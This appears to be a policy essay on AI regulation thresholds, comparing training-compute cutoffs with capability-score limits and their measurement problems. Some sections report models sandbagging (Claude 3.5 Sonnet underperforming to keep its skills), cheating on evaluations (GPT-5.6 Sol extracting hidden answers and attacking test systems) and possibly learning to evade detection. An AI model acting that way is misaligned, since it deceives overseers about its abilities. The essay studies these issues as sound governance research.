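Training compute spans many orders of magnitude, so the round numbers on its scale are powers of ten. Nobody would propose a cutoff of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, just as nobody would propose a voting age of 17 years and 10 months.

But round ages are close together, while each power of ten is ten times the one before. If the best cutoff were 3 × 10²⁵, then 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ would both be wrong by a factor of about three. A small error in an age limit does little harm, but a lawmaker who insists on a power of ten may have to accept a large error.

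American proposals have tended to follow an early precedent of 10²⁶ FLOP, while Europe chose 10²⁵. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 told developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number remained in use. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, American bills took their high thresholds from the order and often added a test based on cost or revenue. A proposed ballot initiative, the California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, also uses 10²⁶.

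The disagreement does less damage than two different speed limits on the same road would. A company that sells a model in both places can follow both laws, and one that has done the tests for Europe can reuse much of the work in California. So governments have only a modest reason to match each other. The main drawback of two focal points is political, because anyone who wants to move either number can cite the other as a respectable precedent.

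### Who can check the count?

Nobody can measure a finished model's training compute by examining it. Developers know the figure from their own records, and the laws mostly rely on them to report it. The European Commission's guidelines let developers use any method they judge accurate to within 30 per cent. If a developer's estimate is 9 × 10²⁴, the actual figure could therefore be slightly above 10²⁵.

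Outsiders can use a data centre's power supply and chips to estimate how much training it could do. A data centre with 100 megawatts of power can run about 70,000 H100 chips. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, these do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so they could reach 10²⁵ in just over four days and 10²⁶ in six weeks. Inspectors can use satellite pictures and electricity records to find such buildings, and to rule out a large training run at a small site. But they can't tell from this evidence whether the owner of a large site trained one large model, trained fifty small ones, or spent the whole time answering customers' questions.

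Records from cloud companies, which rent out chips, could narrow down how much compute a developer used, and so could employees. A company that hid a training run costing over $100 million would have to keep many engineers quiet. Latham & Watkins notes that California requires developers to keep channels for whistleblowers and lets those who suffer retaliation sue.

Honest people can also disagree about what to include, which is a more difficult problem. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the main training run and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. It uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to run an older model that writes *synthetic data*, artificial text for the new model to learn from. The total is 9 × 10²⁵ without the synthetic data and 1.1 × 10²⁶ with it. The preamble to the EU AI Act says to include synthetic data. The Californian wording that Orrick describes does not mention it, so a developer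 there could argue that its model is below the cutoff.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar question, because the model has to generate each attempt before the developer can train on it. Generating takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and training takes about 6. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 20 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains on a quarter of them. Generating takes 4 × 10²⁴ operations and training takes 3 × 10²⁴, so leaving out generation would cut the count by more than half.

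Lawmakers also have to decide who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. If a small firm fine-tunes Llama 3.1 405B with 10²² operations, the resulting model's total is above 10²⁵, but Meta did nearly all of that computation. In California, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the cutoff. The European guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute, which is another arbitrary cutoff. An earlier Californian bill would have had a state agency set the compute threshold for fine-tuned models that cost over $10 million, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

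A limit on training compute is a clear number, and whether a model exceeds it is moderately clear. Measuring a model's training compute is much easier than establishing whether the model is dangerous, but it has become harder as developers do more of their work outside the main training run.

### Exemptions and designations

California applies its cutoff without exceptions. A company cannot ask the state to exempt a model because it is harmless, and officials cannot bring a worrying model under the rules if it used too little compute.

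The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses systemic risks. The developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the cutoff, using criteria such as the model's abilities and number of users. Developers can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

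This gives companies a reason to lobby on both sides of the number. A large developer can afford lawyers and technical experts, so the coaching problem from the licensing panel example could be severe. But Milgrom's argument for limiting discretion applied to decisions that matter a lot to the applicant and little to the organization. Whether a powerful model escapes safety testing may matter a lot to the public, so it could be worth hearing the arguments.

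Also, only a few dozen models a year are likely to come close to these cutoffs, whereas traffic police deal with thousands of nearly identical drivers. On Kaplow's reasoning, regulators could examine each of those models individually, and a fixed rule for such a fast-changing technology may go out of date before it saves much work. The cutoffs are still useful because they spare the developers of thousands of small models an examination that almost none of them need.

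### A number that drifts in two directions

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency triples every year, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train takes a ninth of that two years later, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A model that California's cutoff would have covered in late 2024 could therefore have an equally capable successor in late 2026 that falls far below the cutoff.

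The rate at which algorithms become more efficient is uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, put the improvement at about fourfold a year in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). Aaron Scher later argued in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) that efficiency may improve much faster when developers are matching an ability that already exists.

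| Assumed rate | Compute needed after two years for what took 10²⁶ | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
| Halves every 8 months | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 years |
| Improves fourfold a year | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 years |
| Halves every 5 months | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 years |
| Improves 60-fold a year | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

Even at the slowest of these rates, within four years a cutoff at 10²⁶ would fail to cover models as capable as those it originally covered. Lawmakers who want to keep covering such models have to lower the cutoff.

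Cheaper chips have the opposite effect. As the price of computing falls and investors spend more, ordinary companies will be able to use 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, just as students could eventually buy computers that the old export limits covered. Orrick gives the risk of a widening scope as the reason for California's yearly review. Lawmakers who want to cover only the leading companies have to raise the number.

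So over time the cutoff becomes both too high and too low, and no single number can correct both errors. A revenue test helps with the second error because it can exempt small firms whatever their compute. But some dangerous models may then come from firms too small for the law to cover. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes the legislature's finding that models from smaller developers, or from developers behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future.

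Lawmakers have made the European threshold fairly easy to change and the Californian one harder. The European Commission can amend the 10²⁵ figure without a new act, although the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change. In California, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition, but legislators removed that power, according to the Assembly's analysis. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature has to vote on. The ballot initiative would set a threshold of 10²⁶ that a new commission could adjust by regulation.

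A slow procedure for changing a voting age protects it from impatient majorities, but would help a compute cutoff less because the same number doesn't keep the same meaning over time. By the test used for the export limits, many changes to a compute cutoff would be corrections that the people who set it would have approved of. But companies can present a self-serving increase or decrease as a technical update.

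### What two papers argued in 2024

The most careful case for compute triggers is Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which argues that compute is the best available first filter. More compute generally makes a model more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Developers can estimate compute before they train a model, it costs little to calculate, and outsiders can check it to some extent. Developers who cut compute to stay under the cutoff also usually end up with a worse model. Heim and Koessler thought regulators should use compute to choose which models to examine, and then look at what those models can do. They did not think compute should determine what precautions a developer takes.

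Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. She thought the relationship between compute and ability was changing too fast for anyone to predict which models would be dangerous from the size of the training run. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large 2023 model that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the following year. By the 6ND formula, Llama 3 8B used about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon used about 3.8 × 10²⁴, roughly five times as much.

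Hooker also pointed out that developers can improve a model while adding little to its training compute. They can give it tools, have it learn from a larger model's answers, or let it do more computation when answering a question. She suggested that if governments used compute at all, the cutoff should move automatically, for instance by covering a fixed percentage of the models released each year, and regulators should combine it with other measures of risk. None of the cutoffs in the table above moves in that way.

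Later events support much of her argument. In late 2024, developers began selling "reasoning" models, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The research organization Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model released about five months earlier. Reinforcement learning on a smaller model was giving OpenAI more improvement for its money than a bigger main training run would have. A developer can therefore stay below a cutoff without trying to avoid it. But Epoch expected the decline to be temporary, because OpenAI would run out of cheap improvements and increase its training compute again for GPT-6.

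This does limited damage to Heim and Koessler's argument, because a first filter only has to catch nearly all the dangerous models without catching too many others, and it can do that without ranking them correctly. GPT-5 may have been better than GPT-4.5 with less compute, but a low enough cutoff would have caught both. The experience of these years is mainly evidence against setting a high cutoff and never lowering it.

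### The dispute over 10²⁵

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for regulating advanced AI. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic conceded that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities might eventually make sense. It repeated the two-part test in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

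In October, a draft bill based on the framework leaked. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that the two were connected, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, quickly objected to the number. "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" he asked in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he expected the bill as written to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

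Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that many safety advocates disliked the bill for different reasons, and that Anthropic said it would revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino listed four main criticisms, none of them about the compute cutoff: the states' power to make their own laws, the government's power to block a model, the amount of harm that counts as catastrophic, and whether the bill took account of that summer's safety incidents.

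Sacks discussed the proposed 10²⁵-FLOP cutoff again on 30 November, after Amodei appealed for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that rich laboratories could absorb the cost of the rules more easily than smaller firms and independent developers. He also said the leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the cutoff.

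If Sacks's figure is right, the leading models are above California's cutoff too, but the choice between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ could still matter for the largest developers. Suppose one of them trains one model with 10²⁷ FLOP and five with 5 × 10²⁵ each. California could require a report only on the first, while a cutoff of 10²⁵ would cover all six. Nobody outside the companies can easily confirm how much compute their models used, although supporters of the cutoff praise it for being verifiable.

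Sacks is right that 10²⁵ is within reach of fairly small companies. On the same assumptions as before, it costs about $14 million in rented chips, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But under the June framework such a start-up would have no duties, because it would not meet the second test. The objection is stronger against the draft bill. Rijo (2026) describes the bill's two tiers in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*. Anyone who has trained or started to train a model above 10²⁵ is a frontier developer, and the $500 million revenue test applies separately. How much a small firm would have to spend therefore depends on which duties the final bill gives to the lower tier.

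Rijo also reports that the bill counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning together. California's law does too, but it covers only companies that do enough training themselves to reach its threshold. Without a similar condition, a small firm that fine-tuned another company's large model could have trouble knowing whether it had "trained" a model above 10²⁵. Congress could fix this by adding such a condition, without changing the number.

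The deeper disagreement is about what the cutoff is for. Sacks asks whether 10²⁵ FLOP is still the frontier. If the aim is to cover the most advanced developers, that number does look out of date, since the leading models use a hundred times as much compute. Anthropic says it based its criteria on how much training a potentially dangerous model needs. On that view, the cutoff should not rise just because the leaders have moved further ahead, and should probably fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples yearly, 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026 achieves about as much as 9 × 10²⁵ did two years earlier, which is more than twice what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Whether such a model is dangerous enough to regulate is an empirical question, which the amount of compute used for GPT-6 or the largest Claude does not help to answer.

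Both sides also have a stake in the cutoff. Anthropic is large enough to afford compliance, and rules that burden its smaller competitors would help it. But its framework exempts most of those competitors, and a cutoff of 10²⁵ could bring more of Anthropic's models under regulation than 10²⁶ would. A higher cutoff would benefit any company that trains efficiently, whatever its size.

### From a trigger to a ceiling

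Some people want to stop large training runs instead of regulating them. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and a limit on how fast anyone may run one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic, published a draft treaty that year with a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would also put training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under international supervision. The two ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand, so governments do not yet have an obvious number to choose.

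MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is far below what companies already use. Training Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 took 38 times as much compute. A data centre with 70,000 H100s could reach the ceiling in about ten hours, so inspectors could not rely on noticing an illegal run from outside. The treaty would therefore control the chips. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the ceiling, so a small hidden group could not do much.

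Drift is a bigger problem for a ceiling than for a trigger. If efficiency tripled every year, after two years a developer could do with 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP what took 10²⁴ when the treaty began. To keep the same level of ability out of reach, governments would have to lower the ceiling to match and reduce the permitted group from 16 chips to about two. Each reduction would make equipment that people already own illegal or subject to inspection. To avoid this, the draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, but such research is much harder to detect than a building full of chips.

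A government that secretly trained a more powerful model might gain a military or economic advantage over those that complied. Drivers keep to one side of the road because they expect others to do the same, but expectations alone would not keep governments under a compute limit, so other countries would have to be able to punish violations. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, a run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ would be hardly more dangerous than one at the limit, and other countries might not think it worth a confrontation. They would be more likely to respond if they had an easy way to do it, such as cutting off the supply of chips. Another difficulty is that nobody knows how much compute a catastrophic model would need, and writing a limit into a treaty would not change that. In the Barrett and Dannenberg experiment, groups that did not know the threshold for a loss mostly failed to avoid it.

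California is considering a different type of limit. In November 2026, state officials recommended a power to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also want the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A cap on recursive self-improvement would apply to the activity however much compute it used, so better training methods would not make the cap obsolete. But inspectors would have to establish how much of the work people had done, which is much harder than counting chips.

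## Would a limit on AI capability scores hold?

A cap on training compute limits capability less over time, because developers keep learning to train more capable models with the same amount of compute. A *capability score*, a number obtained by testing what a trained model can do, avoids that problem. A government worried about models breaking into well-protected computers could test them on a series of break-ins and count the successes. A model that succeeded too often would be over the limit whether it took 10²⁷ FLOP to train or 10²⁴.

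Replacing a limit on training compute with one on capability scores would reverse the change in drink-driving law, which moved from sobriety tests to breathalysers. A capability score is like a sobriety test, and training compute is like a breath reading. The breath reading measures danger less directly, but any two officers would get nearly the same result.

None of the compute laws in the previous section bases its cutoff on a capability score. But AI companies have tied their own precautions to capability levels since 2023, so there is some experience to draw on.

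### One model with three time horizons

Of the four things that make a number easy to check, agreement is probably the hardest to achieve with a capability score. In June 2026, the non-profit METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depends on how METR treats such attempts.

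| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

If a law banned models with a time horizon above 40 hours, one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be legal by the first method and illegal by the other two. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Long tasks are easy to cheat on, and only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

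Counting cheating as failure is sensible when developers use high scores to promote their models, but under a ceiling it lowers the score of a model that breaks into the test. The model then looks safer, even though breaking into systems may be exactly what the government is worried about.

METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it is an expert's judgement, and a limit on scores was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

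### The software around the model

A model's score also depends on its *harness*, the software that passes it information, carries out its actions and decides what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports twelve scores for one model on one set of puzzle games, using two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort. The Standard harness lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. These are eight of the twelve scores:

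| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If the limit were 50 per cent, nine of the twelve scores would be over it and three under it. More effort doesn't reliably raise the score, since the model did worse on the Standard harness with low effort than with none. Puzzle games are not dangerous, but a test of cyberattacks could have the same problem.

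ARC Prize publishes both sets of results because the Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the tools its maker designed for it. Readers can easily mix them up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that same harness.

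OpenAI had complained about the harness before Astra came out. Its paper *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again from the beginning. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has a good case that the second figure is closer to what customers get. But it was arguing for a higher score, and under a legal ceiling it would have good reason to defend the harness that gave the lower one.

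A law would also have to say whether the score should come from a version of the model with safeguards or one without them. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. A tester who used the ordinary version might therefore record many refusals and learn little about what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. METR, by contrast, received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without these safeguards.

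### Faulty questions

Even with an agreed harness, the questions may be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that companies used for years to compare models at programming. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems, which is one in six of the whole set. In one case the automatic check required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so it rejected correct solutions.

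OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce some of the problems or the official answers, evidently because they had seen them in training. It recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, instead, and later audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation.

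Suppose that 30 of the 100 tasks in a legal test are impossible because of faults like these. A model that solves 70 per cent of the sound tasks scores 49, which is below a ceiling of 50. Other faults raise the score. Some checks in SWE-bench Pro pass incomplete work, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' own records. We have no reason to expect the two kinds of error to cancel out.

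Police can check a breathalyser against a sample with a known amount of alcohol. No AI model has a known level of ability that could be used to check a capability test in the same way, so people tend to find a test's faults only by reading through its tasks.

### A model that recognises the test

A model might be able to stay under a capability limit by *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below its ability, whereas a drunk driver can't choose to pass a breath test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report also considers sandbagging.

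The clearest demonstration comes from an older paper, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test and let it read a document saying that a score above 50 per cent would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic skills. It got 34 per cent right, compared with 99 per cent when the document gave it a reason to do well. This shows that a model that knows about a cutoff can deliberately score below it. The researchers had told the model to pursue progress in mathematics, so the result doesn't show that models deliberately underperform by default.

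Good behaviour on a test is hard to interpret for the same reason. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra never did. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better training, which is the natural reading. But METR had warned in June that if later models misbehaved much less, they might only have learned to avoid detection, and that nobody could rule this out by testing a finished model from outside.

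### Five attempts at a low score

Chance alone can put a model on the wrong side of a cutoff. Suppose the law sets a ceiling of 50 per cent on a test of 100 tasks, and a model has a 52 per cent chance of solving each task. The number it solves has a mean of 52 and a standard deviation of

√(100 × 0.52 × 0.48) ≈ 5

so a score of 49 or less is only about half a standard deviation below the mean. It will happen in about 31 per cent of runs. If the developer may run the test five times and report the lowest result, the chance that at least one run is below the ceiling is

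1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵ ≈ 84%

Lengthening the test to 1,000 tasks reduces the chance of a score below 50 per cent, but only to about 10 per cent for one run and 40 per cent for the lowest of five runs.

The government could instead use the highest score from five runs. The model at 52 per cent would then pass only about three times in a thousand, but a model whose true rate is 48 per cent, which ought to pass, would fail about nine times in ten. Averaging the runs treats the two models more evenly.

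The example assumes that the model has the same, nearly even chance of solving each task, independently of the others. Real scores may vary less between runs, because a model tends to solve the same easy tasks each time. But a developer who wants a low score doesn't have to rely on luck, because it can also change the harness, the instructions and the reasoning effort.

### Finding out after the model exists

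A developer can calculate a model's training compute before ordering the chips, but it can't know the model's capability score until there is a model to test. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that tests over the previous few days had led the company to conclude "last night" that it could no longer rule out its highest level of cyber risk for Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. Until that evening, people inside the company had been working with the model under weaker requirements.

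Late notice is manageable with a trigger, because a company can add safeguards before it sells the model. With a ceiling, a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that scores 53 must either discard it or argue that the true score is 49, and it will have plenty of grounds for that argument. The model can also be stolen or misused during the dispute.

Companies can try to forecast the result. Anthropic has a threshold for when AI doubles the pace of AI progress. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company told American securities regulators on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain of this. Such a forecast gives more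 notice than any test could, but outsiders have no measurement to check it against.

### Thresholds made of words

Most of the companies' thresholds are descriptions of what a model can do, not scores. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find unknown security flaws of every severity and build working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It gives the same rating to a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

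It isn't clear how many systems are "many", or how well defended a "hardened" one must be. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws. Experts then watched Astra break out of a protected browser and take full control of a protected operating system. OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical. Another company could have decided from the same evidence that one browser and one operating system are not "many".

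Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which the company also calls CB-1 and CB-2:

- CB-1 covers models that can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe.
- CB-2 covers models that can significantly help stronger groups, such as moderately funded teams with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

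These descriptions match what people fear much more closely than any test score does. They are also standards, like Montana's speed law, because somebody has to decide afterwards what counts as significant help. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision on risk assessments, with approval from the board and a separate trust in some cases.

New York's teachers raised the exam scores of students they knew, and a developer judging its own model has far more at stake than they did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how the company's earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have brought very costly precautions or even a pause. Companies don't always give in to this incentive, since OpenAI did declare Astra Critical and delayed parts of its development.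 But OpenAI also judged its own safeguards sufficient, and it launched the model two days after the declaration.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, was the most prominent attempt to make capability thresholds binding. The company pledged to pause if a model reached the next level before the matching safeguards were ready. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that pledge.

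Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in an accompanying post. One was that its preset levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated." Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and by the time such a study ends there are stronger models. Another reason was competition. Anthropic thought that if one company stopped while the rest continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

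Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically speed up research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when all competitors with such models can make a strong case that their models are safe and Anthropic's precautions fall short of theirs. Neither situation depends only on what Anthropic's own model can do.

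The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund had mixed views. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep.

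Whether this was a lapse or a correction depends on which reason led to it. The people who wrote the 2023 policy probably did not know how inconclusive the tests would be, and might have written it differently if they had. Competition, however, was foreseeable from the beginning, so it is weak evidence of a correction. Williams and Freund note that the original policy already allowed for looser restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless competitor, and that the second version broadened this exception.

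The thresholds have changed too. The earlier policy had one for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. In February the company dropped it and kept only the higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. By August it had also revised that threshold and the one for novel weapons. The company didn't need a legislature's approval for these changes, and there was no obvious round number that would have made new wording awkward to choose.

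### A fixed test and an outside tester

A law could remove much of the uncertainty by specifying in advance the tasks, the harness, the version of the model, the number of runs and the treatment of cheating. Astra would then have one score instead of twelve. The law might have to be very detailed. The documentation for the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* lists even the hardware used, because it may affect the result.

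Developers can prepare for a fixed test. Nvidia reduced the one feature of its chips that the export rule counted, and a developer could train a model to fail the listed tasks while leaving most of its ability intact. Keeping the tasks secret makes this harder, but it also prevents developers from checking their scores beforehand and outsiders from discovering that 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

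Fixed tests also become obsolete quickly. The best scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Once every leading model scores close to 100, the test can no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a merely good one, and someone has to choose a new test and a new cutoff.

An outside tester would have no reason to report the lowest of five runs. Moving the grading to other schools helped end the inflated scores in New York, and outside testing might help here in a similar way. But outside testers currently depend on the companies. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what METR published. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

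Dario Amodei proposed a stronger system on 30 November 2026. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and regulators could block their release or their use inside the company. This would take the decision away from the people who gain from a low score, but it would not settle whether GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11 hours or 270 hours.

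### A margin below the limit

Washington's police allow for error in a driver's favour. With dangerous models, it may be better to err the other way and set the working cutoff below the level that causes concern. On the 100-task test, if the government wants less than a one-in-a-hundred chance of passing a model whose true success rate is 50 per cent, it can accept only scores of 37 or less. A model with a true rate of 40 per cent, well within the limit, would then fail about seven times in ten.

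Such a margin covers only random error. If a model is deliberately underperforming on the test, or a better harness would double its score, the regulator needs a much larger margin and has no formula for calculating it.

Anthropic's first policy had a margin measured in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. The company would set its tests to leave a sixfold buffer and test again after each fourfold increase, so that a model should not go from clearly safe to dangerous between two tests. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes an informal estimate that effective compute was growing 35-fold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about six months and a fourfold increase takes just under five. The second version of the policy dropped the buffer in 2024 because the company thought the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large it should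 be.

### Compute first, then a test

The two kinds of number have different weaknesses, so a law could use both, much as Heim and Koessler recommended. A compute threshold would determine which models must be tested, and the results would help determine what happens next. European law already works partly like this above 10²⁵ FLOP. The combination still misses a capable model trained with little compute, and it can miss later improvements. A change of harness raised Astra's score from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent without further training, so its training compute would not have changed. Retesting at fixed intervals would catch some of these improvements. Anthropic's second policy required a new assessment after six months of such improvements, even if effective compute had not grown fourfold.

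The EU relies on judgement for models below its cutoff of 10²⁵. The Commission may designate such a model if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model above the cutoff. An annex to the AI Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the amount of compute, the kinds of input and output, the number of users, and the results of capability tests, with attention to how independently the model can act and which tools it can use. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, but the annex sets no such number for test results.

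The law defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve, and the Commission doesn't have to update a score every few months. But a model may also escape designation because others have overtaken it, even though it can still do everything that made it worrying a year earlier. The developer of a small but capable model also gets little warning. Even if it calculates that its training compute is below 10²⁵ floating-point operations, it can't tell whether the Commission will designate the model anyway.
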